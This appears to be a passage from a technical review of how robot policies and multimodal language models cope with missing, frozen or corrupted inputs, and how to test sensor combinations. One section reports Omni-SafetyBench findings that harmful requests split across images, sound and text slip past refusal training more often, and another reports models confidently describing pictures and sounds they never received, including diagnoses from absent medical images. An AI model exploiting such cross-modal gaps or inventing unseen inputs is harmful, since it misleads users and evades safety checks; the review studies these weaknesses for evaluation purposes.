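Proprioception made almost no difference when both cameras worked. It helped considerably when a camera's image was black, but much less when the image was frozen. A tester who compared only robots with working cameras might therefore leave proprioception out as useless.

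The robots' commands changed over time much as in the 10 cm example. With a frozen wrist picture, π0.5 with proprioception at first moved in almost exactly the same direction as with working cameras (median cosine similarity 1.00 in the first second). Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, the similarity was −0.10, so the directions were no longer related. Black pictures could change the direction immediately.

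### Failed attempts that do more damage

A robot that fails by standing still does less harm than one that sweeps dishes off the table, so Suh and colleagues also recorded contact with other objects, contact forces and joint speeds, using 150 attempts per condition.

When a robot controlled by π0.5 with proprioception had a faulty wrist camera from the start, it displaced other objects by more than 2 cm in 42.7% of attempts with a frozen picture and 5.3% with a black one. Contact forces stayed above 100 newtons for at least a quarter of a second in 36.0% of attempts with a frozen picture and in none with a black one. The commanded movements were about the same size in both cases, so larger movements do not explain the difference.

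Suh and colleagues describe black and frozen camera pictures as leading to similarly low success but different harm. However, the robot succeeded in 21.3% of attempts with a black picture and in none with a frozen one. Failed attempts last longer, leaving more time for collisions.

Two other results show that the difference in harm is real. Within the first 105 control steps, about five seconds, the robot displaced other objects in 2.0% of attempts with a black picture and 23.3% with a frozen one. GR00T without proprioception never succeeded with either fault, but it had long periods of high force in 0% of attempts with a black picture and 33.3% with a frozen one, and it exceeded a joint's speed limit in 18.0% and 90.0%, respectively.

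A black picture was worse than a frozen one, however, when the robot was already holding something. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts with a black picture and 6.7% with a frozen one. For GR00T, the rates were 42.7% and 6.7%. A frozen picture still shows an object in the gripper, which may be why the policy kept holding it. With proprioception, drops were rare, and the difference between the two faults could be due to chance.

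### What the wrist camera was needed for

Suh and colleagues tested which details mattered by hiding selected things from one camera while leaving them in the simulated world. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, the success rate fell to between 0% and 2.7%, although the scene camera still showed them. When they hid them from the scene camera, the success rate was between 36.0% and 82.7%.

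Proprioception could replace lost visual information about the robot itself. When the scene camera no longer showed the arm and the gripper's palm, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of attempts without proprioception and 63.3% with it. When the wrist camera no longer showed the objects, proprioception made no difference to success, since the position of a cup cannot be determined from joint angles.

In another test, the researchers moved the target by 3 cm in only one camera's picture. When the gripper was within 6 cm of the target, moving it in the wrist picture changed π0.5's planned movement 87% as much as moving it in both pictures, while moving it in the scene picture had only 3% as much effect. At distances of 24 to 40 cm, the figures were 61% for the wrist picture and 38% for the scene picture.

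The policies' dependence on the wrist camera was mostly avoidable. When the wrist camera's image was black, GR00T with proprioception succeeded in 8.0% of one set of tasks, but in 93.3% after training that included black images. The scene camera and joint sensors therefore already provided enough information for most of these tasks.

Tests on a real WidowX arm, with ten trials per condition, gave similar results. The robot had to put a block in a bowl, using π0.5 trained on 100 demonstrations. With proprioception, it succeeded in all ten trials when the cameras worked, nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when that image was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Without proprioception, it failed every trial in which the scene camera's image was black or frozen.

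Ten trials are too few to show that freezing is worse than blackout here, since the 95% intervals for five and nine successes overlap (about 24–76% and 60–98%). The benefit of proprioception is much clearer: with a black scene picture, it raised successes from zero to nine. Two of those nine successes also involved contact with other objects, which a success rate does not show.

### Remedies that raise success and contact

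Suh and colleagues then trained π0.5 with black images in 20% of the training samples. The next table shows success rates (in percent) on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks with proprioception. Some values are averages of two training runs.

| Black pictures in training | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera, 20% of samples | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
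| Wrist camera, 20% | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either camera, 10% each | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

Training with black pictures from one camera did not help when the other camera failed. It partly helped when the same camera's picture froze, but this benefit mostly disappeared when training split the black pictures between the two cameras. Designers who expect frozen pictures should therefore include them in training, or detect them and mark them as missing.

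Training did not always reduce the robot's physical effects on other objects, even when it raised success. When the scene camera froze, training reduced the share of attempts in which the robot displaced other objects from 25.3% to 6.0%. But when the wrist picture was black and the policy had no proprioception, training raised success from 0% to 56.0% and contact with other objects from 0.4% to 3.5% of control steps. Some of this contact is normal, since the rate was 2.3% with working cameras. With a frozen wrist picture, the same training did not help, and contact rose from 5.9% to 10.0%.

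Their other remedy, which needs no retraining, replaces a camera's features with their average over normal pictures when the software detects an all-black or exactly repeated picture. For π0.5 with a black scene picture, this raised success from 22.7% to 64.7% but also raised the share of attempts with displaced objects from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black picture had suppressed movement, whereas the policy acts on the average as if it were a valid view. The remedy reduced both failures and collisions when the scene camera was frozen from the start.

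Substituting the average could also make results worse. When the wrist picture went black around the time of the grasp, the substitution lowered the number of successes from 115 to 76 out of 150. At that moment, the policy requires the location of the particular object, which an average over many scenes cannot provide.

### Restoring damaged pictures

A dirty lens or a poor connection spoils only part of a picture, so software may be able to repair it before it reaches the policy. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, trained a network called the Corruption Restoration Transformer to do this. It learns from pairs of clean and artificially damaged frames with the loss

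$$L = 10\,L_{\text{pixel}} + L_{\text{structure}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

The first two terms keep the output close to the real picture, pixel by pixel and in local brightness, contrast and structure. The last term is a GAN objective, whose low weight limits the risk of realistic but invented details.

They tested the network with π0.5 and a smaller VLA, SmolVLA, on ten LIBERO tasks and 50 tasks from another simulator, Meta-World. Each table cell gives the success rates in percent, first without restoration, then with it.

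| Damage | π0.5, LIBERO | SmolVLA, LIBERO | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 → 89 | 43 → 33 | 58.0 → 47.0 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 → 89 | 16 → 11 | 33.0 → 40.6 |
| Random noise | 87 → 79 | 13 → 4 | 27.6 → 34.6 |
| Black lines over 20% of the picture | 62 → 89 | 1 → 15 | 20.0 → 41.4 |
| Black lines over 50% | 2 → 87 | 0 → 3 | 20.6 → 32.2 |
| Water drops | 68 → 87 | 11 → 15 | 40.0 → 43.3 |

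Restoration raised π0.5's success with heavy black lines in the pictures from 2% to 87% without retraining the model. With random noise, however, it lowered success from 87% to 79%, although Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this change among the recoveries. It also lowered SmolVLA's success on undamaged pictures by 10 or 11 points. The researchers propose switching on the restoration network only when software detects damage, which would avoid the loss on undamaged pictures.

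These tests are easier than real faults in one respect, because Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues trained a separate network for each simulator, using frames from the same tasks and the same five kinds of damage as in the tests. A black square removes everything behind it, so the network, like any other reconstruction method, can only guess what was there.

### Learning by trial and error with missing sensors

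The policies described so far learned from demonstrations. Even when views were missing in training, they practised on situations recorded while a person was in control. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. If sensors fail during that training, the policy also experiences the states that its own mistakes lead to and can learn to recover from them.

An early version of this idea, Sensor Dropout, appeared in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017). In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies* (2025), Skand, Pandit and colleagues applied it to robots with more sensors. Their policy receives a flag showing whether each joint or body sensor is available, and a transformer leaves out missing images. At each training update, the method picks a random group of sensors, never all of them, and drops each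 one in the group with a set probability.

Skand and colleagues tested the loss of single sensors on Walker, a simulated two-legged figure, and on Cassie, a two-legged robot. With all sensors working, ordinary policies earned returns (total rewards) of 900 to 950 on Walker and 320 to 350 on Cassie. When the researchers replaced a failed sensor's values with zeros, some failures hardly affected Walker's return, while others cut it to between a fifth and a twentieth of the best case. Cassie could not walk at all with this method.

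Skand and colleagues also trained a network to estimate the missing values from the previous ten states. This helped, but less than training with missing sensors did. They suspect that small errors in the estimates push the robot into unfamiliar states, where the estimates get worse.

Stopping is not always a safe response. When Cassie's left shin sensor fails and the robot cuts power to its motors in mid-squat, it falls over. With the training method, it continues to walk almost normally. The method assumes that other software has already detected the failure, and the walking experiments excluded sensors that the motor controllers need. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes a driving agent that detects failed cameras and switches them off.

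Training a robot to handle faulty sensor data can make it perform worse when the data is good. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), a robot used lidar to steer through a map with areas of sensor noise. Training with noise raised the success rate of one learning algorithm, PPO, from 35.2% to 54.0% with the largest noisy area, but lowered it from 83.0% to 68.0% without noise. The same training helped another algorithm, TD3, much less. Its success rate rose by less than three points from 51.4% with the largest noisy area, and fell from 87.2% to 69.6% without noise.

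### Brief outages and lasting ones

A robot that remembers its recent sensor readings can cope with a short gap, because those readings are still nearly right. Many tests of sensor failure in reinforcement learning use short gaps like this. In *When Sensors Fail*, Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026) trained policies for four simulated bodies, with sensors that failed individually and in groups. A transformer that received recent observations had the highest median return in all four tasks when sensors failed. With all sensors working, a simple network without memory often did best.

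The failures in this paper are brief and intermittent, although it describes them as persistent. At each step, a group of working sensors has a 55% chance of failing, and a failed group has a 90% chance of recovering. Outages therefore last 1.1 steps on average, and only one in a hundred lasts more than two. Each sensor works about 61% of the time, so a recent reading is almost always available. The results are good evidence for using memory when a connection drops in and out, but they provide little evidence about a camera that stays off for the rest of a task.

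Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss of reward:

$$\text{expected loss} \le \frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i (1-\pi_i)\,h_i .$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the share of time that sensor i works, and $h_i$ is the average size of its reading. When the sensor fails, its reading is replaced with zero. $L_\pi$ limits how much a change in the readings can change the action, $L_Q$ limits how much a change in the action can change future reward, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. By this formula, a policy that responds half as strongly to its readings has half the maximum expected loss.

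This bound does not depend on how long outages last, which seems odd for a robot in a closed loop. Duration is absent because the proof assumes that the robot's state is independent of which sensors are out at that moment. This assumption is plausible for brief, random flicker but fails for a lasting fault, because the fault itself moves the robot into different states, such as one with its gripper 10 cm beyond the cup.

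Other results also suggest that short interruptions do little harm. In *Learning to Fly* (2026), intermittently losing the picture barely affected drones that followed a target by camera, while visual noise reduced the reward of the learned policies by 25% to 27%. *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot* withheld observations for varying lengths of time in many common robot tasks and found that they were rarely critical. Observations were more valuable when the task included random disturbances, which fits the closed-loop example, since a robot cannot work out from memory where a cup has rolled.

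A robot can also adapt to lasting faults by continuing to learn while it works. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this with a simulated running robot controlled by several networks, each of which saw only some of the sensors. After a joint sensor's readings shifted, as they might after a hard impact, the robot could not move unless it kept learning. With further learning, the versions whose networks each saw 50% or 70% of the sensors recovered almost completely. When a sensor failed altogether, the 50% version recovered only partly. The robot keeps moving with a faulty policy while it recovers, which is harmless in a simulator but could cause damage in a real kitchen.

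## Language-model agents that read text, images, audio and video

A robot usually has the same sensors all day, but a general assistant may get a typed question, then a photo with a spoken question, then a video without sound. Language models that accept all these inputs mostly share one design, which resembles that of the VLA models. Each modality m has its own encoder $E_m$ for the raw input $X_m$, and a connector A turns the resulting features into tokens:

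$$H_m = A\big(E_m(X_m)\big).$$

Each non-text token contains as many numbers as a text token. The software arranges the tokens from all the inputs in one sequence, and the language model learns to predict the next piece of the answer from the whole sequence.

The sequence can have almost any length. If a video has no sound, its sequence contains no sound tokens, and no placeholder is needed. A user can therefore technically enter any subset of the modalities.

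But training only teaches a model to use the combinations of inputs it was trained on. In *XModBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave VideoLLaMA 2 a picture or video and four written answers, and it chose correctly 66.8% of the time. When they gave it text and four pictures or videos to choose from, it scored 26.5%, barely better than guessing. The encoder's training can also be too narrow. Models whose sound encoders were trained mainly on speech did much worse with music and environmental noise.

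### Flex-M3 and training on arbitrary subsets

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Flexible Large Multimodal Models with Arbitrary Modality Combinations*, train a model on samples with different sets of inputs. Their method, Flex-M3, requires text and video in every sample. Other inputs, such as depth or sound, may be absent. It works in four steps:

1. For each absent input, a small network estimates its tokens from the text, the video and a set of learned vectors.
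2. For each extra input that is present, a compressor reduces the features to a few tokens (32 in the version built on BLIP-2).
3. A second compressor combines the real and estimated tokens.
4. The language model receives the result together with the text and video.

During training, Flex-M3 sometimes hides an input that is present and compares its estimate of that input's tokens with the real ones. It adds the squared difference, multiplied by 0.001, to the usual language-model loss.

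The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the BLIP-2 version on three tests: NExT-QA (events in everyday videos), MUSIC-AVQA (musical performances) and SQA3D (rooms scanned in 3D). "Learned padding" replaces absent inputs with learned tokens that don't depend on the sample.

| Test | Text and video only | Trained on complete samples only | Learned padding | Flex-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
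| NExT-QA | 73.00 | 72.30 | 74.22 | 74.82 |
| MUSIC-AVQA | 76.28 | 70.93 | 81.17 | 81.94 |
| SQA3D | 51.69 | 50.33 | 53.25 | 53.48 |

The paper's abstract reports gains over complete-sample training of 2.29% on NExT-QA, 3.15% on MUSIC-AVQA and 11.01% on SQA3D. Its tables show that the last two figures are swapped and that the gain on NExT-QA is between 1.5 and 2.5 points, depending on the number of extra inputs.

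Much of this gain probably comes from having more data. Zhao and colleagues divided each dataset equally among all combinations of extra inputs, and the model trained on complete samples got only one share. For MUSIC-AVQA, which has four extra inputs, that share was a sixteenth of the data. Learned padding used all the samples, and Flex-M3 beats it by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Leads this small may be due to chance, because the paper lists scores of 69.86, 70.90 and 71.34 on a small part of NExT-QA for what appears to be the same Flex-M3 model.

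Compression did matter in that smaller experiment. The model scored 69.86 with both compressors and 68.21 with neither, which was lower than the 68.98 of a model with only text and video.

Zhao and colleagues also removed extra inputs during use. On NExT-QA, Flex-M3's accuracy stayed about the same with up to 70% of them missing, while accuracy with learned padding fell. However, these extra inputs were optical flow, depth and surface directions, all of which other networks had computed from the video, so removing them removed no information. When the video itself was missing, accuracy on the smaller set fell from about 71% to between 45% and 47%.

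Sound is harder to estimate because a silent video doesn't determine it. On MUSIC-AVQA, the estimated sound tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real ones, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for the three inputs computed from the NExT-QA videos.

### The same question in six forms

XModBench measures how much a model's accuracy depends on the modality of the question. A barking dog, for example, can appear as a picture, a recording or the words "dog barking". The benchmark presents each of 10,220 questions in six forms, for a total of 61,320. Each form uses one modality for the question and another for the four possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the question's modality before the arrow and the answers' modality after it. "Picture" includes video.

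| | Sound → text | Sound → picture | Text → sound | Text → picture | Picture → sound | Picture → text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 58.9 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 60.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 62.0 | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.6 | 50.5 | 76.3 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 48.6 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 66.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 13 models that accept all three modalities. Replacing text with sound lowered its accuracy by 28 points when the question was a picture and by 21 points when the answers were pictures. Wang and colleagues add these two gaps to get a "modality disparity" of −49, so the average loss is about half that.

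Most models also did better when they chose among texts than among pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher when it matched a picture to a text than when it matched a text to a picture, though the paper's discussion of this result reverses the direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that favours text as output. It may also arise because choosing among four pictures requires the model to process four pictures instead of one.

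The spread of the six scores is an imperfect measure of consistency. The standard deviation is 11.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for people, but only 0.5 for PandaGPT, which scored about 25% in every form because it was guessing. A model can also get the same score in two forms while answering different questions correctly. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 88.6% and 58.9% means that it answered at least about three in ten questions correctly in one form and incorrectly in another.

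### Redundant and contradictory inputs

An additional input can raise accuracy for some models and lower it for others. When Wang and colleagues added matching sound to questions with pictures, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 88.6% to 89.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell from 85.2% to 79.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) measures which input a model relies on. Each test starts with a video, an audio recording and a text that all show or describe the same thing, such as someone playing a guitar. People could identify it 93% to 95% of the time from any one of the three. The question asks for a fact about it, such as how many strings the guitar has. The researchers replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about something else and tested ten models, including Gemini 2.5, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen3-Omni.

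Replacing the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing the video lowered it by 6.1, and replacing the sound had almost no effect. When only one original input remained, the models averaged 79.6% with text, 68.7% with video and 36.4% with sound. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that their texts may be richer than the other inputs, which could partly explain the reliance on text.

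Every question included the option to abstain. When all three inputs had been replaced, people abstained about 98% of the time, while the models did so between 14% and 81% of the time. Gemini 2.5 abstained in about 60% of these cases, and it gave its chosen answer an average probability of 97%, down from almost 100% with the original inputs. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step lowered its abstention rate from 81% to between 51% and 58%.

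The results with two replacements are harder to interpret. The three inputs then usually show three different things, yet the human annotators almost always judged the original answer still right, probably because the answer options seldom include one that fits a replacement. In real use, where there are no answer options, abstaining could be the sensible response to these contradictions.

### Inventing a picture

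If a photo fails to upload, an assistant should report that it has no photo. Unlike a robot with a frozen camera, the model has a sign that the photo is missing, because its input sequence contains no image tokens.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by asking questions about pictures in 20 subject areas without supplying any pictures. On average, the models described details of the non-existent pictures, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the researchers added instructions that are common in benchmark tests.

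The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of non-existent medical images, 200 times each. Overall, it diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings or refused to diagnose. Its diagnoses included melanoma and heart attacks that would need immediate treatment.

A model that invents a picture can still answer correctly. On six benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the pictures. Some of this is luck, since a model that scores 50% with pictures on a four-option test would keep half its accuracy by guessing without them. But Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and on new questions from the same benchmark it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing cannot explain that result, so the wording must have revealed many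 of the answers, as it did in SNLI-VE.

Telling a model that the picture is missing changes its behaviour. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that there was no picture and asked to guess than when the prompt left this out. This instruction acts as an availability flag, so testers who include it when looking for questions that can be answered without a picture will miss some.

A model may also ignore a picture it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the answer alone doesn't reveal this, so it compares a model's answers with and without the picture.

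### Inventing a sound

Missing sound causes similar errors. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still answered 46.6% of questions about the sound correctly after the sound was removed from videos, and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite answered 59.2% correctly. The models inferred the answers from the pictures instead of abstaining.

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos of falls, crashes and breaking objects, with the sound removed, replaced with the sound of another video or shifted in time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each model gave about the altered sound.

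| Model | Sound removed | Sound swapped | Sound shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 13.4 | 18.3 | 46.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 19.0 | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 4.2 | 19.9 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.0 | 37.3 | 1.4 |
| Ming-flash-omni-2.0 | 54.9 | 15.5 | 20.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 9.9 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly reported sound in every original video but was right about only 13.4% of the silent ones. Its average accuracy was therefore 57%, compared with 50% for a model that always reported sound. Qwen3-Omni judged every original video to be synchronized, and nearly every shifted one too. Both models would have scored perfectly on these questions if the test had used only unaltered videos. The error rates are probably higher than for ordinary videos, because the researchers chose scenes that strongly suggest a particular sound.

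Prompting the model to check may not be enough. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested eight open models on questions containing a false detail about the picture or sound, with an answer option for reporting the error. None of the prompt changes it tried solved the problem, even when the prompt warned that a detail might be false.

Targeted training helped more. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Its score for judging synchronization rose from 34.3% to 83.1%, while its results on general video tests hardly changed. On another dataset, the score rose from 36.8% to 56.4%. But training on shifted sound helped only marginally with removed or swapped sound until the researchers added examples of those faults. Training robots with black images from one camera had a similar limit.

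### Does safety training carry over?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but they can't include every combination of input types in training. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converts 972 harmful requests into 24 versions each, using text, images, video and sound, making 23,328 tests. Because the underlying request stays the same, differences in a model's responses show how much its safety depends on the form of the input.

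A model that doesn't understand a spoken request may seem safe. If it understands half of such requests and gives harmful answers to 40% of those, its overall rate of harmful answers is only 20%. Pan and colleagues therefore first check whether the model can describe the input, and count only the requests it understands. Five language models judge the answers by majority vote, which matched human judgments of whether an answer was harmful in 89.6% of a sample of 500.

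The table shows the percentage of understood requests that led to a harmful answer, for seven of the 11 models tested.

| Model | One modality | Two modalities | Three modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 26 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 20 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5 | 37 | 37 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18 | 47 | 60 |

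Good results with one modality did not reliably predict good results with several. VITA-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar rates with one modality, but with three, VITA-1.5's rate was more than three times Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro also gave harmful answers more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the request combined modalities. The paper's summary score hides this. With a for the rate of harmful answers and r for the rate of explicit refusals, it defines the score as

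$$\frac{(1-a)(1+0.5\,r)}{1.5}.$$

For three modalities, the paper lists 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rates in the same table give about 0.64 and 0.79. Averaging over the different versions could explain a small discrepancy, but not the 0.11 gap for Gemini 3 Pro.

These comparisons don't show what caused the differences, because the models' training data are largely unknown. Pan and colleagues tested this more directly by giving MiniCPM-o 2.6 additional safety training with four datasets, two of text and two of images with text. The next table again shows the percentage of understood requests that received harmful answers, for one version of each combination.

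| Additional training | Text | Image and text | Sound and text | Image, sound and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 62.3 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 40.5 | 26.8 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.6 | 13.6 | 16.9 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.7 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 20.1 |

Safety training carried over only partly to new combinations of inputs. Training on HH-Harmless reduced harmful answers by 63% for text but by about 35% when the request included an image. Training on VLGuard, which contains no sound, cut the rate of harmful answers by two thirds for requests combining sound and text. The rate for image, sound and text together was still almost twice as high as for image and text.

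The reductions outside the training combinations are substantial, especially after training with images, although Pan and colleagues emphasize the failures there. The datasets may differ in more than their modalities, so the advantage of the image datasets may not be due to the images. All the test requests are harmful, so the results don't show whether the model began to refuse harmless ones.

The researchers then converted one text dataset and one image dataset into all four forms and trained a separate model on each version. Training in the same form as the test worked slightly better than training on the original data. The improvement was smallest for requests with image, sound and text, so adding the missing combination to the training data did not fully solve the problem. Three methods that intervene only while the model is answering did worse than training with images and left harmful-answer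 rates above 30% for every combination except text alone.

A later benchmark, *MCBench* (2026), also evaluates safety with pictures, speech and other sound together. Developers' own tests can be narrower. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card addendum on sensitive conversations describes an evaluation of disallowed requests that combine text and images, which doesn't show how the model responds to other combinations.

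Among closed models, only the Gemini family appears in the main results of XModBench, Omni-SafetyBench and Wen and colleagues' sound tests. XModBench and the sound tests left out OpenAI's models because the interfaces the researchers used did not accept sound and pictures together. The newest Gemini model tested was 2.5 Pro in XModBench and 3 Pro in Omni-SafetyBench, so neither covers Gemini-3.1-Pro, which failed most of the tests with removed or swapped sound. The experiment on whether safety training carries over used only MiniCPM-o 2.6, not its successor, MiniCPM-o 4.5.

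## How to test a system across sensor combinations

The driving benchmarks showed that testing one fault at a time can miss serious weaknesses. But testing every combination soon takes too long, so a tester has to choose which ones to test.

### A plan for four sensors

Suppose the kitchen robot has a scene camera (S), a wrist camera (W), joint sensors (J) and a touch sensor (T), and always receives its written instruction. There are 15 availability patterns with at least one sensor:

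| Sensors present | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Four | SWJT |
| Three | SWJ, SWT, SJT, WJT |
| Two | SW, SJ, ST, WJ, WT, JT |
| One | S, W, J, T |

Removing J means hiding the joint readings from the policy, since the motor controllers still need them.

If the developer trains the policy with modality dropout, they should leave out some patterns, such as SJ and WT, to test whether the policy can handle patterns that were not in its training. The policy still trains on the scene camera and the joint sensors together in SWJT, so this does not test unseen combinations. To test the scene camera and the touch sensor as an unseen combination, the developer has to train another model without SWJT, SWT, SJT and ST, which leaves 11 patterns for training. Starting from weights trained on complete recordings would spoil this test. A new type of sensor needs a separate test in which the task model is trained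 without that sensor, as in ModalBed.

Sensors can also be frozen or noisy. Four sensors with four possible states each (working, absent, frozen, noisy) give 4⁴ = 256 conditions, and 175 of them leave at least one sensor working. If the faults can be present from the start, or begin after 30% or 60% of the task, the 174 faulty conditions become 522, and the fault-free one makes 523. At 100 attempts per condition and two minutes per attempt, the robot would have to run continuously for 73 days. Allowing only one faulty sensor at a time reduces the plan to 37 conditions and about five days.

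### Choosing among eight million patterns

The UK Biobank data in Rheude and colleagues' comparison have 23 modalities, which can form 2²³ − 1 = 8,388,607 combinations. Testing them all at one second each would take 97 days.

One solution is to test the most common patterns of missing inputs. If each of 23 inputs is missing 1% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are present 79% of the time, exactly one is missing 18% of the time and exactly two are missing 2% of the time. The 277 patterns with at most two inputs missing (1 with none, 23 with one and 253 with two) therefore cover 99.8% of cases.

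Shared causes can change these frequencies a great deal. Losing one blood sample, for example, could remove a patient's protein, metabolite and biochemistry results together. If failures were independent, exactly these three results would be missing in fewer than one in a million cases, but losing one sample in 200 would raise that to about 0.5%. Logs of real failures are therefore a better guide than separate failure rates.

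Rare faults may deserve many tests if they cause serious harm. A tester can multiply each fault's frequency by its expected harm and distribute the trials in proportion to the results. In simulations by Suh and colleagues, π0.5 displaced other objects about eight times as often when the wrist camera's picture was frozen as when it was black. If harm is measured by how often objects are displaced, frozen pictures should get about as many tests as black ones when black ones are eight times as common.

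A third approach is to cover every pair of inputs. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays, which are minimal lists of tests that include every combination of values for any t parameters. For t = 2, the list must include tests of each pair of inputs with both present, both absent, only the first present, and only the second present. For the four-sensor robot, five tests are enough: SWJT, S, W, J and T.

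Eight tests are enough to cover every combination of present and absent for each pair of 23 inputs. The first test includes all the inputs. Each input is then left out of four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each input. There are 35 such sets, which is enough for 23 inputs. Any two of these sets overlap, so at least one test leaves out both inputs in a pair. Because the sets differ, each input in the pair is also left out of some test that includes the other.

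This efficiency has drawbacks. The seven incomplete tests are missing an average of 13 of the 23 inputs, so if the model fails one, the tester cannot tell which pair caused the failure or whether too little information remained. None of the robot's five tests covers the loss of just one sensor, which is probably the most common fault.

Covering arrays are more useful for conditions that leave the task solvable, such as lighting, object type and when a fault begins. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used handwritten digits to show that combinatorial coverage can help select demanding test sets. A covering array includes every combination of values for any t parameters, but a failure may depend on more than t, so testers usually add random combinations.

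### Comparisons that locate a failure

A low score without the scene camera does not show what went wrong. In the invented example from the beginning, the policy scored 90 with both cameras and 70 without the scene camera, and the specialist scored 80.

Suppose the developer then trains the policy further with the scene camera missing from some samples, and the retrained policy succeeds in 78 scenes without the camera. A control policy given the same amount of extra training on complete recordings succeeds in 74. If the camera freezes instead of switching off, the original policy succeeds in 50.

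| Comparison | Difference | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Full input and reduced input | 90 − 70 = 20 | the total loss |
| Full input and specialist | 90 − 80 = 10 | what the camera adds for a policy built to use it |
| Specialist and reduced input | 80 − 70 = 10 | the loss that better training or design could avoid |
| Control and original policy, both without the camera | 74 − 70 = 4 | the benefit of extra training in general |
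| Retrained policy and control, both without the camera | 78 − 74 = 4 | the benefit of training with the camera missing |
| Camera off and camera frozen | 70 − 50 = 20 | the harm from acting on old pictures, which a perfect fault detector could prevent |

Without the control, the developer would credit missing-camera training with all eight points. The developer should also test the retrained policy and the control with every sensor working, because the new training may lower performance in that condition.

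The specialist needs as much tuning as the multimodal model. A poorly tuned specialist makes the removed sensor look more informative than it is and the avoidable loss look smaller. Rheude and colleagues found that 82% of the papers they surveyed reported single-modality baselines, but these baselines did not get the same tuning as the proposed methods.

### Choices that change the verdict

Two benchmarks can both test how a policy handles a lost camera but measure different abilities. Jiang and colleagues note that *LIBERO-Plus* shows the policy a black frame from the start, whereas their MAIL-Bench stops delivering frames partway through. A policy trained with MINT, which ignores pictures flagged as missing, could do well on MAIL-Bench and still fail if a broken camera delivers black pictures while its flag remains at 1, meaning "present". MAIL-Bench's software can also simulate black,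 frozen and delayed pictures, but these do not count towards the official score.

The ranking of two faults can reverse depending on when they occur, as it did for black and frozen wrist-camera images in Suh and colleagues' tests. A test plan for a robot that picks things up therefore needs to include faults both before and after the grasp.

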